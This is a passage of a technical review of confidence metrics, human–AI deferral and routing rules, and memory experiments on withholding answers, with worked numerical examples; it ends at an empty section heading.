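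The correction can reverse a comparison. In the three language models that Servajean and Servajean tested, AUROC2 closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC2 when judging sentiment than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when telling speech from writing, but a lower M-ratio. AUROC2 is more useful for choosing which verdicts to accept, because that choice depends on the order of the verdicts, whatever its cause. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer, because a value well below 1 means that the confidence could improve even if the verdicts did not.

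Meta-d′ also applies to fewer kinds of task. It was designed for tasks with two possible answers, such as labelling a sentence accurate or inaccurate, and does not directly fit a network that chooses among 1,000 image classes. Researchers can fit the model to open questions by relabelling the answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may break the model's assumptions, and some researchers refuse to do it. Researchers have also recently challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency to be confident.

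The assumption that the two bell curves have equal widths also matters. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers whose curves had different widths, and found that an equal-width model fitted the data well if it assumed that the observer had better insight into one kind of answer than the other. Similarly, a model with different widths fitted data from simulated observers who had equal widths but better insight into one kind of answer. Confidence data alone may therefore not show whether a person has poor insight into her "inaccurate" verdicts or receives noisier signals from one kind of sentence.

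### Confident errors in AURC

Combined scores have a different problem, which is how much they weight each error. AURC averages selective risk over all coverages. Suppose that a judge gives ten verdicts and the most confident one is wrong. That error raises the selective risk by 1 when the user accepts one verdict, by 1/2 when the user accepts two, and so on down to 1/10. It therefore adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293, to AURC. An error in last place only counts when the user accepts everything, and adds 0.01. With generalised risk, an error adds the same 1/10 at every coverage from its own place onwards, so its contribution to AUGRC (taken as a plain average) falls in equal steps:

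| Place of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The gap widens in larger samples. Zhou and colleagues show that the weight of an error in AURC approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of verdicts with lower confidence. This weight averages 1 but has no upper limit. Among 10,000 verdicts, AURC weights an error in the most confident verdict about 14 times as heavily as one in the middle of the confidence ranking, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

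Most of that extra weight comes from very low coverages, which few users would choose. As a result, a judge can be worse than another in both accuracy and AUROC2 and still have the better AURC. This is true of judge Q if, from most to least confident, judge P's ten verdicts are one wrong, seven right and two wrong, and Q's are three right, three wrong, three right and one wrong.

| | Accuracy | AUROC2 | AURC | AUGRC |
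|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.269 | 0.170 |

P's selective risk is lower than Q's at every coverage from 0.5 upwards, and the two are equal at 0.4. Q has the better AURC only because of its first three verdicts. Q is the better choice for a user who wants only three cases settled, but such users are unusual.

Traub and colleagues found a real case like this on CIFAR-10. One system used a network that had learned to produce a score for withholding predictions. The other got its confidence signal by averaging a network's outputs over repeated runs with parts of it randomly switched off. The first system had better accuracy and AUROC but a worse AURC, mainly because of four confident errors out of 446 errors in total. The researchers found that many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC may therefore magnify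 labelling mistakes, which is a concern wherever the reference labels come from fallible people.

In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to training networks with AURC. They note that AURC gives "extremely large weights" to confident examples, although the order among those examples often means little. Their own training loss gives the same weight to every example above a chosen confidence.

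### Five requirements for a combined score

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the use of selective risk for a purpose it does not suit. Selective risk describes only verdicts that the system has already accepted, which suits a patient whose scan it has just classified. But a researcher comparing whole systems does not yet know which verdicts a future user will accept, and should ask how often an item will end in an accepted error. Generalised risk answers this question. They then list five requirements for any score that averages over thresholds:

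| Requirement | Meaning | Scores that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The score responds to both accuracy and ranking | AUROC2 |
| Monotonicity | Improving either one, with the other fixed, improves the score | AUROC2, AURC, Brier score |
| Ranking interpretability | The ranking part reflects how far the order is from a perfect one | AURC |
| Flexibility of confidence | The score accepts any confidence signal, including one from outside the judge | Brier score |
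| Flexibility of error | The score works with measures of error other than right or wrong | AUROC2 |

AUGRC meets all five requirements. The last one matters when verdicts can be partly right, for example when a network outlines a tumour and gets most of its edge correct.

They tested whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice. They took 13 confidence methods and six image datasets from an existing benchmark, drew 500 random resamples of each test set, and ordered the methods under each score by their average rank across the resamples. The top three methods differed between the two scores on five of the six datasets. Each score gave a stable ranking, so the differences reflect the choice of score and not chance. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the method that had learned to abstain rose from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC.

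This shows that the choice of score matters, but not which ranking is right. To decide that, one has to accept the requirements, and the first already assumes that a score should combine accuracy with how well confidence ranks the verdicts. Galil and colleagues would reject that assumption. Traub and colleagues reply that accuracy and confidence ranking are hard to separate in practice, because training a network to give better confidence often changes its verdicts too.

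Monotonicity is harder to dispute, but it doesn't determine how much weight accuracy should get relative to ranking. AUGRC sets that relative weight, which varies from judge to judge. For a judge with an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC2 of 0.85, one percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as four points of AUROC2. At an accuracy of 0.99 and the same AUROC2, it improves AUGRC about as much as 16 points. AUGRC therefore mostly measures accuracy when judges are very accurate.

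### Subtracting the best possible score

Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy from AURC. Their excess-AURC is a judge's AURC minus the AURC it would have if its confidence ranked every correct verdict above every wrong one. The difference should reflect only how poorly the confidence signal ranks the verdicts. This works in the investment example, where model B gets a perfect score of zero.

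Galil and colleagues show that excess-AURC fails as a pure ranking score when judges' confidence is uninformative. They compare a judge with 20% accuracy to one with 80%, both of which state the same confidence every time. Neither judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so a pure ranking score should be the same for both, but their excess-AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178, respectively.

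A more accurate judge does not always get a better score. When confidence is useless and the sample is large, excess-AURC equals −a ln a, where a is accuracy. This rises until accuracy reaches about 37% and then falls, so a judge with 5% accuracy would score 0.15, better than the one with 80%.

The same subtraction works better with AUGRC. Traub and colleagues point out that it leaves (1 − AUROC2) × a(1 − a). Both of these judges get 0.08, but a judge with 50% accuracy and useless confidence gets 0.125, so the score still depends partly on accuracy. Dividing by a(1 − a) removes this dependence and leaves 1 − AUROC2.

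### Reporting an operating point

All these areas average over thresholds, most of which a particular user will never set. When the user already knows what error rate is tolerable, the most natural number to report, according to Galil and colleagues, is the coverage at that rate. If the workload fixes the coverage instead, one can report the selective risk at that coverage. Both numbers depend on accuracy and ranking, in the proportion that matters to that user. In the investment example, a user who needs more than 95% accuracy gets a coverage of 0 from A and 0.4 from B. With judges P and Q, a user who must settle half the cases faces a risk of 0.2 with P and 0.4 with Q, while a user who settles only three cases faces a risk of 0.33 with P and 0 with Q.

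Ding and colleagues also want users to see the coverage, because it largely determines the running cost. Each refused prediction triggers an expensive fallback, such as a larger model or a human expert.

The drawback is that the result applies to only one setting. Traub and colleagues compare it to judging a medical test by its sensitivity at a single specificity, which can badly misrepresent the test's overall performance. Users often do not know their requirements in advance, or change them later. A single point is also unreliable when the target is strict. If 200 verdicts pass the threshold and the tolerable error rate is 1%, the sample may contain two errors but not three, so one wrong reference label can decide whether a judge meets the target. If researchers choose the threshold on the same items they use to report coverage, the coverage will tend to look higher than it will be on new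 items.

As a compromise between a single point and a full area, Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk over only the coverages that a user might choose. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for the same purpose. Over coverages from 0.5 to 1, the average selective risk is 0.19 for P and 0.41 for Q, the reverse of their order under the full AURC.

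## Theory: why two separate curves do not settle who should judge

Every curve and score so far describes one judge. An item the judge withholds either drops out of the plot or receives a fixed penalty, k. In mixed oversight, where human and AI judges check AI outputs together, a withheld item goes to another judge, who may also get it wrong. Neither judge's curve shows how well the other will do on that item.

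### The routing rule

Suppose that either an AI or a person can label a sentence accurate or inaccurate. Let m be the chance that the AI's verdict on this sentence is right, and h the chance that the person's would be, given everything one can know before sending the item to either of them. A wrong verdict costs 1, and the person's time costs k more than the AI's. Leaving the item with the AI costs 1 − m on average, while sending it to the person costs 1 − h + k. The person should therefore get the item when

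h − m > k

If the person is always right, h is 1 and the rule becomes 1 − m > k, which is Chow's rule. If the person is fallible but equally accurate on every item, Chow's rule still works with a higher threshold, k + 1 − h. It fails when h varies from item to item.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the rule for cascades, in which a cheap model passes some items to a more expensive one. They also show that a wrong routing decision increases the expected loss by exactly the distance between h − m and k. If h − m is 0.06 and k is 0.05, keeping the item with the AI adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, so a router needs good estimates mainly where the two judges differ a lot.

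When the person has time for only a few items, they should get the ones with the highest h − m. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about one sentence and the person has a 65% chance, while for another sentence the chances are 75% and 95%. A person with time for one should get the second, even though the AI is less sure of the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, capping the share of referred items is equivalent to setting some value of k.

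Both chances depend on what information the router has. A doctor may have notes that the AI lacks, but nobody knows whether they will settle the case until the doctor reads them, so h is an average over what they might contain. A router given only the AI's confidence must use one value of h for all items with the same confidence. If it is also given the topic of each sentence, it can use different values of h for drug doses and dates.

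### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" for training a model to make this choice. Earlier methods trained a model to pass on difficult items by giving it a fixed penalty for each pass. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the loss from the other decision-maker's prediction on the item. They prove that the two methods are equivalent if this loss is the same on every item, as it is when the other decision-maker never errs.

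Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind, and so has low confidence in those cases. With a fixed penalty, it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide them despite its low confidence. The same reasoning applies to a doctor whose errors fall mainly on one group of patients.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, added a limited budget of human effort. They wanted to divide photographs of the retina between doctors and an algorithm that detects diabetic eye disease. Each photograph gets a triage score, which is the doctors' chance of error minus the algorithm's, and the photographs with the highest scores go to the algorithm. This is the ranking by h − m in reverse order. The budget complicates the division because doctors can use time saved on one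 photograph to read another. If the budget is enough for one doctor reading per photograph and the algorithm takes half the photographs, each remaining photograph can have two readings, which changes h.

To estimate the scores, Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict the doctors'. The second network's training label was whether the doctors had disagreed with each other about a photograph, so a photograph counts as easy if they all gave it the same wrong grade. Even so, ranking cases by both predictions worked better than ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

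In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train the verdicts and the routing together. Their network has one output for each label and one for "defer". Its training loss falls as it puts more probability on the correct label and, if the person's recorded verdict was right, on "defer". With ideal training, each label's output is proportional to the chance that the label is correct, and the "defer" output is proportional to h. Suppose a sentence has a 70% chance of being accurate and the person has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. Dividing 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 by their total, 1.8, gives outputs of 0.39 for "accurate", 0.17 for "inaccurate" and 0.44 for "defer", so the network defers. This is the routing rule with k = 0, and Mozannar and Sontag say their analysis can easily include a penalty for each query. *Mastering Multiple-Expert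 Routing* (2025) describes later versions that choose among several experts.

The training data must include the person's verdict and the correct label for each item, but need not include the person's confidence. A simpler method trains the AI by itself, trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this method can fail when the AI can only learn simple rules. In their example, a person judges the larger of two groups of items perfectly, and the AI can only separate labels with a straight line. An AI trained by itself is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. An AI trained alongside the person learns only the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the person. This second AI can be no more accurate than the first across all the items, but it is more accurate when combined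 with the person.

### One hundred items

The gap between separate curves and joint performance shows up even with two fixed judges who only distinguish "confident" from "unsure". Suppose both judge the same 100 items:

- The AI is right on 76 of its 80 confident items and 12 of its 20 unsure ones, or 88 in all.
- The person is right on 45 of 50 confident items and 30 of 50 unsure ones, or 75 in all.

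One plan is to accept the AI's confident verdicts and send its 20 unsure items to the person. Whether this helps depends on how well the person judges those particular items.

With an even spread, the person is confident about 10 of the 20 and gets 9 right, and is unsure about the other 10 and gets 6 right. That makes 15 right, where the AI would have got 12, so the pair gets 76 + 15 = 91. With shared difficulty, the person is unsure about all 20 and gets only 10 right. The pair then gets 76 + 10 = 86, which is worse than the 88 the AI would get alone.

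| | AI right | Person right, even spread | Person right, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's 80 confident items | 76 | 60 | 65 |
| AI's 20 unsure items | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| All 100 items | 88 | 75 | 75 |

Both judges' curves are identical in the two cases. The AI's confident verdicts have a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 0.05, with H2 = 0.86 and F2 = 0.33. The person's have a coverage of 0.5 and a selective risk of 0.10, with H2 = 0.60 and F2 = 0.20. These numbers barely constrain the result of the plan. The person makes 25 errors in all, so they could be wrong on all 20 referred items or right on all of them, and the pair could reach anywhere from 76 to 96 correct verdicts.

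The routing rule leads to different decisions in the two cases. On the AI's unsure items, h − m is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 with an even spread, so a referral is worthwhile if the person's time is valued at less than 0.15 of an error. With shared difficulty, h − m is −0.10, so a referral is a mistake even if the person's time is valued at zero.

With an even spread, the person is right on 75% of both the AI's confident items and its unsure ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that in such a case a router can use the AI's confidence alone. Their general condition is that sorting items by m gives the same order as sorting them by m − h. This also holds with shared difficulty, where m − h is 0.14 on the AI's confident items and 0.10 on its unsure ones. If a regulation required the person to judge 20 items, assigning them the AI's unsure ones would still reduce accuracy the least.

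The condition fails if the person is right on only 7 of the AI's 20 unsure items and on 68 of the other 80, which is also compatible with the same curves. Then h − m is −0.25 on the unsure items and −0.10 on the confident ones. Sending the person the 20 unsure items gives 83 right, while sending 20 of the AI's confident items, chosen at random, gives 86 on average. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe this kind of failure when the second judge is a specialist who is very good at some items but poor at the ones the first judge finds hard. They also describe a failure when some items have random reference labels. The AI has low confidence in these items, but nobody else can do better, so referring them wastes the second judge's time.

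### Comparing confidence across judges

The curves do not show whether we could ask both judges how confident they are and follow the higher number, because each curve depends only on how a judge ranks its own items. That ranking is sufficient for deciding which answers to withhold, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows for a single classifier, but comparing confidence between two judges also depends on the numbers themselves.

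Suppose the AI in the example reports 95% confidence on its confident items and 60% on its unsure ones, which matches its accuracy, and the pair uses the answer of whichever judge reports higher confidence. If the person reports 99% when confident and 97% when unsure, the pair always uses the person's answer and gets 75 right. If the person reports 58% and 55%, the pair always uses the AI's answer and gets 88 right. The person's two curves are the same in both cases. The two judges' ratings mean the same thing only if the person reports 90% and 60%, which would match the person's accuracy.

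Raghu and colleagues had this problem with their retina network, whose outputs were poorly calibrated and on a different scale from the doctors' error rates. To convert the outputs, they ranked the photographs by output, drew one doctor's grade at random for each photograph, and counted how many grades called for a specialist. If that count is k, a photograph's converted probability is the chance, over the random draws, that it ranks among the top k.

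Even when two judges are calibrated, following the more confident one can give worse results than always following the less accurate one, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In a small example, two judges, R and S, label items accurate or inaccurate. Each is right on 45 of the 50 items where they are 90% confident and on 30 of the 50 where they are 60% confident.

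| Items | R's rating | S's rating | R right | S right | More confident verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 90% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | | | 75 | 75 | 70 |

R is right on 90% of the items it rates at 90%, but on only half of those where S is unsure. A rating that is calibrated on its own can therefore be miscalibrated once the other judge's rating is known. This matters for a rule that compares ratings, because it acts on the items where the ratings differ.

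Peng and colleagues' theorem covers every fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict, including averaging and majority votes. If a rule never does worse than the least accurate judge, it must always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain. That exception allows one judge to decide while the other only overrules obvious mistakes. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that combining judges usually fails. Peng and colleagues note that combining judges succeeds if their judgments are independent, or if there is data on how their verdicts and the correct answers occur together. One can't simply assume that a person and an AI judge independently, so the remaining option is to use such data.

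### Judging in turn or both at once

A person can report confidence in a judgment only after making it. A router that compares the person's confidence with the AI's therefore needs the person to judge every item, so it saves no human work. Jitkrittum and colleagues make the same point about cascades, where comparing the two models' confidences means running the larger model on every input.

AI-first routing avoids this by using only the AI's confidence. The AI judges every item, and a person judges only those where the AI's confidence is below a threshold. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues used this method in *Human-AI Complementarity* to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences, and it did better than either judge alone. They attribute this to the AI's fairly good calibration and to people's accuracy falling less than the AI's on items where the AI had low confidence. Only the second is essential,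 because one can set the threshold from a labelled sample even if the AI is miscalibrated.

The alternative is to have both judge every item and take the more confident verdict. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this with people who never met. In one study, 38 participants each decided which of two brief displays contained an odd patch. Koriat paired them by accuracy and, for each trial, took the more confident member's verdict. These verdicts were correct 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of 19 pairs. Koriat reports in the supplement that the gain was larger on trials where a pair's choices were less dependent on each other.

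The method fails on misleading items. In another study, participants compared the lengths of irregular lines, and Koriat included many pairs of lines that most people get wrong. On those, the more confident of two participants was right only 17% of the time, while the two individually were right about 25% of the time. Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in answers that more people share, whether or not those answers are true. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who picks Canberra. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, medical experts were likewise less confident about cases on which other experts disagreed, whether or not the majority was right.

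The members of Koriat's pairs were also similar in ability, which a person and an AI may not be. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) applied the rule to 29 pairs whose members differed more. It measured each member's sensitivity by how sharply their choices changed with the true difference in contrast. Taking the more confident verdict did better than the better member alone when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity, and worse below that. As in Koriat's study, the ratings were first rescaled so that both members had the same average and spread. This slightly helped well-matched pairs but hurt unequal ones. Rescaling removes the effect of a habit of giving high ratings, but it also removes the higher average confidence that a better judge should have, so it can't replace calibration.

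The same pairs had also made joint decisions, sometimes after talking and sometimes after only seeing each other's ratings. When the two members' abilities were unequal, these decisions were better than the rule's. The members tended to follow whoever had the higher AUROC2, which suggests they had noticed whose confidence was worth trusting.

In the 100-item example with an even spread and calibrated ratings, taking the more confident verdict on each item gets 91 right if ties go to the person. AI-first routing also gets 91 right, but with 20 human judgments instead of 100. The extra 80 judgments do not raise the total because the person never gives a rating above the AI's 95%. With finer ratings, a person who was sometimes almost certain could correct some of the AI's four confident errors, which AI-first routing never sends to the person.

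### The joint risk–coverage curve

A graph of a human–AI system should therefore also count errors on referred items. Konuk, Welch and colleagues proposed the joint risk–coverage curve in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Its horizontal axis is coverage, c, the share of items that the AI decides, and its vertical axis is the error rate of the whole system. They define the height of the curve as the sum of the model's risk and the humans' risk at that coverage.

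The sum is correct only if each term counts errors as a share of all items. With an even spread, the AI makes 4 errors on the 80 items it decides and the person makes 5 on the other 20. The system makes 9 errors in 100 items, so its error rate is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. Adding the judges' error rates on their own items would give 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, which is not the error rate of anything. If r(c) is the AI's selective risk and e(c) is the person's error rate on the items the AI leaves, the joint risk is

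J(c) = c × r(c) + (1 − c) × e(c)

The first term is the AI's generalised risk. The second is the equivalent for the person, but on items selected by the AI's confidence, so it does not come from the person's own risk–coverage curve, which uses the person's confidence to select items.

Konuk and colleagues call each term an "error-rate" without naming its denominator. The choice of denominator makes no difference at the two ends of the curve, where one judge decides everything. But they also say that a useless confidence signal produces a straight line joining the ends, which is true only if both denominators are the total number of items. In the example, useless confidence would leave the error rate on the items each one judges at 0.12 for the AI and 0.25 for the person, however the items were divided, so adding the two rates would give 0.37 at every coverage between the ends.

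| Share the AI decides | Even spread | Shared difficulty | Random referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The AI's own risk–coverage curve is the same in both cases, and its selective risk falls from 0.12 to 0.05 as coverage drops from 1 to 0.8. Konuk and colleagues warn that such a curve makes it look best for the AI to abstain from everything, since abstentions carry no penalty. The joint curve is lowest at a coverage of 0.8 with an even spread and at a coverage of 1 with shared difficulty.

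The routing rule can also be read from this graph. Lowering the coverage slightly hands the person the items at the AI's threshold, which replaces the AI's errors on them with the person's, so the slope of the joint curve at that point equals h − m for those items. With an even spread, the slope between 0.8 and 1 is 0.03/0.2 = 0.15, the value found earlier. Handing over more items is worthwhile as long as the slope there is greater than k. Jitkrittum and colleagues reverse the axis, plotting error against the share deferred, and call the graph a deferral curve.

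Drawing the whole curve requires the correct answers and both judges' verdicts on the same items. If the person has judged only the items that the AI referred at a coverage of 0.8, one can draw the part from 0.8 to 1, but cannot tell whether referring more would help. The curve is also specific to the setting that produced it. Konuk and colleagues studied ultrasound images of ovarian tumours and found that the best share of judgments to give the AI fell when the images came from unfamiliar hospitals or machines. They caution that a threshold chosen on old data may not suit a new place.

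## Experiments in which people could withhold answers

People who may answer "I don't know" decide for themselves how confident they must be to give an answer, whereas someone else sets that threshold for the judges in the systems described so far. Memory researchers built their own version of the risk–coverage curve while studying how people make this decision.

Laboratory studies of memory traditionally counted how many words from a list a person could recall, but a court cares more about whether a witness's statements are true. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. If she names no one else, her quantity score is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she adds a wrong fourth name, her quantity score is still 60% but her accuracy falls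 to 75%.

On a test with one answer per question, this accuracy is 1 − r, where r is the selective risk. Quantity is the share of all questions for which people report a correct answer, which is (1 − r)c, or aH2. When people have to answer every question, both scores equal a.

### Taking the same test twice

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They took the same test again, but could leave questions blank without losing money. Students gained one shekel (about 50 cents) for each right answer. Under a small penalty, they lost one shekel for each wrong answer, and only a random sample of 15 questions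 was scored. Under a large penalty, they lost ten shekels for each wrong answer, and every answer they gave was scored.

The two rounds separate two abilities, monitoring and control. The first round measures monitoring, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. The second round shows control, which is how she uses that confidence to decide what to report, including where she sets her threshold. Only 1.1% of answers changed between rounds, so students became more accurate by leaving answers out rather than by remembering more.

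The students with the large penalty happened to know slightly more, so Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, adjust the second-round scores for this difference. Dividing quantity by accuracy gives the approximate coverage:

| Test | Condition | Accuracy, 1 − r | Quantity, (1 − r)c | Coverage, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Must answer all | 46.7% | 46.7% | 100% |
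| Written answers | Small penalty | 77.5% | 40.5% | 52% |
| Written answers | Large penalty | 87.1% | 36.3% | 42% |
| Five options | Must answer all | 63.5% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Five options | Small penalty | 85.3% | 49.1% | 58% |
| Five options | Large penalty | 90.3% | 41.9% | 46% |

With written answers, the small penalty led students to drop 48% of their answers, but quantity fell by 6 points, so about one in eight of the dropped answers was right. The large penalty led students to drop a further 11% of answers, about 40% of which were right. On the five-option test, about a third of the answers dropped first were right, as were nearly two thirds of those dropped next. These shares are rough because they come from comparing different groups of students, but on both tests students lost more right answers for each wrong answer they removed as they grew stricter.

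Students lost more correct answers by withholding on the five-option test than on the written one, partly because a blind guess among five options is right one time in five and a student cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones. The average gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.87 for written answers and 0.68 for the five-option test. Lucky guesses would be more common for someone who labels sentences accurate or inaccurate, because there are only two options.

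Under the small penalty, a student gains on average by answering if her chance of being right is above 50%. Under the large one, the chance must be above 10/11, or 91%. In Chow's terms, the cost of a referral, k, is 1/2 in the first case and 1/11 in the second. To estimate each student's actual threshold, Koriat and Goldsmith looked for the rating that best divided the answers she reported from those she withheld. The average threshold was 61% under the small penalty and 84% under the large one. Students therefore moved their thresholds in the right direction, but, if their ratings were calibrated, by less than they needed to maximize their average earnings.

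The payment rules may explain part of this. With written answers and the large penalty, the average student reported about 23 right answers and 3 wrong ones, for a net payoff slightly below zero. But Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay a loss, which limited how much an error could cost. In one of their earlier experiments, a single wrong answer forfeited all the winnings, and a quarter of the participants reported no wrong answers.

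A single confidence threshold for each student correctly predicted 92% of the decisions to report or withhold an answer. The average gamma correlation between confidence and the decision to report was 0.97 for written answers and 0.93 for the five-option test, higher than the correlation between confidence and correctness. Students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better guide.

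### Misleading questions

The first experiment changed the penalty and left the questions alone. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith kept the small penalty for everyone and changed the questions, to see what happens when monitoring is poor. They gave 30 students 90 questions that required written answers. A third of these were ordinary, and a third were deceptive, such as "Who composed the 'Unfinished Symphony'?", to which many people confidently answer Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert. The rest were so hard that few people could think of any answer. By mixing 12 ordinary questions with 18 very hard ones, Koriat and Goldsmith obtained a set on which students knew about as little as on the deceptive set:

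| Questions | Accuracy when forced to answer | Accuracy of reported answers | Quantity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary and very hard | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

On the mixed set, withholding answers raised accuracy from 11% to 63%. On the deceptive set, students answered roughly a third of the questions and got only about one in five of those right, although they needed to get half right to break even. Their thresholds were similar for ordinary and deceptive questions, at 68% and 63%, but their monitoring was much worse on the deceptive ones, with a gamma of 0.26 compared with 0.90 on the ordinary ones.

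The same 30 people produced all these results, so a person's curve depends on the kind of question, and a curve measured on one kind can badly misrepresent how that person will do on another. This is a strong reason for caution in applying the experiments to mixed oversight. The participants were student volunteers recalling facts, and none judged anything written by an AI. A fluent, false sentence in an AI's summary might mislead a reader as a deceptive question does, but only an experiment with such sentences could establish that.

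### The quantity–accuracy profile

Koriat and Goldsmith also used the first-round answers to calculate how each student would have scored at thresholds she did not choose. For each threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, they kept the answers whose ratings reached it and calculated accuracy and quantity. They call the plot of both scores against the threshold a quantity–accuracy profile.

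Accuracy and quantity together give the selective risk and coverage at each threshold, so anyone can redraw a profile as a risk–coverage curve. The profile's left-hand end gives the value of a, so anyone can convert it into a type-2 ROC curve too. Unlike those two curves, the profile also shows the stated confidence at each point.

A simulation in the paper explains why the last gains in accuracy reduce quantity the most. Suppose a person gets half her answers right, and her ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a threshold t, she reports a share 1 − t of her answers, and their average chance of being right is (1 + t)/2. Her quantity is the product of the two, (1 − t²)/2. Raising t from 0 to 0.5 increases her accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers her quantity from 50% to 37.5%. Raising t to 0.9 increases her accuracy to 95% but lowers her quantity to 9.5%.

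A profile shows all the scores a person could achieve with her knowledge and monitoring. Her score in the second round is a single point, and its distance from the best available point measures her control. Goldsmith and Koriat illustrated this by comparing, among the students who had written their own answers, the eight with the best monitoring and the eight with the worst. The two groups scored almost the same when they had to answer everything. When they could withhold answers, the good monitors could reach higher accuracy and quantity than the poor monitors at any threshold.

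The good monitors also chose better thresholds. Under the large penalty, they earned 5 points less than their best threshold would have given them, while the poor monitors earned 29 less. The poor monitors would have done best to report only answers they rated at 100%, but their average threshold was 57%. Each figure comes from only a few students, and Goldsmith and Koriat found the best thresholds afterwards from the students' own answers, so the point differences overstate the shortfall they could have avoided.

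If a checker has good monitoring but a badly chosen threshold, her manager can collect her confidence ratings and set the threshold for her. If her monitoring is poor, no threshold will help much, and the items should go to another judge.

Measuring someone's profile may also change the threshold they choose. In the second experiment, half the students did the free round first, and their average threshold was 56%, compared with 75% for those who had already answered and rated every question.

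### Higham's type-2 analysis

Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, argued that type-2 signal detection theory was a viable alternative to the profile and could reveal things the profile does not. In two experiments, participants answered questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, and lost either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. If a right answer earns one point, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 20% with the first penalty and above 80% with the second.

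The smaller penalty is traditional and is known as formula scoring. On a question with five options, a blind guess gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so it earns nothing on average. The penalty is fair if a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. In that case, the test-taker should be most confident in the known answers, and confidence in the guesses should be unrelated to whether they are correct. The type-2 ROC curve would rise straight up the left edge and then run in a straight line to the top right corner.

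For the second experiment, Higham computerised the test and collected confidence ratings to draw type-2 ROC curves. He reports that these curves ruled out the know-or-guess model. A better model has two bell curves of equal width, one for confidence in right answers and one for confidence in wrong answers. People therefore have partial knowledge, and even their lower ratings help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Galvin and colleagues had shown that equal widths cannot hold for an observer telling two signals apart, so Higham's model may fit these exam questions but not every task.

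Type-2 analysis does not require ratings. Higham's method treats reporting an answer as high confidence and withholding it as low confidence, which gives one point on the ROC plot. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment with written answers, H2 was about 0.87 and F2 about 0.22 under the small penalty, and they were about 0.78 and 0.10 under the large one. On the equal-width model, the centres of the two bell curves are 1.9 standard deviations apart under the small penalty and 2.0 under the large one. The larger penalty made students stricter but barely affected their monitoring, as expected, because they had given their ratings before they heard about any penalty.

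In a University of Southampton overview of his research, Higham says that people taking formula-scored tests are underconfident and set too strict a threshold for answering, which lowers their scores. But the students Koriat and Goldsmith tested set too lenient a threshold when the penalty for wrong answers was large. People may have no general tendency to withhold too many or too few answers, since the right threshold depends on the penalty and they seem to adjust to it only partly.

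### Goldsmith's reply

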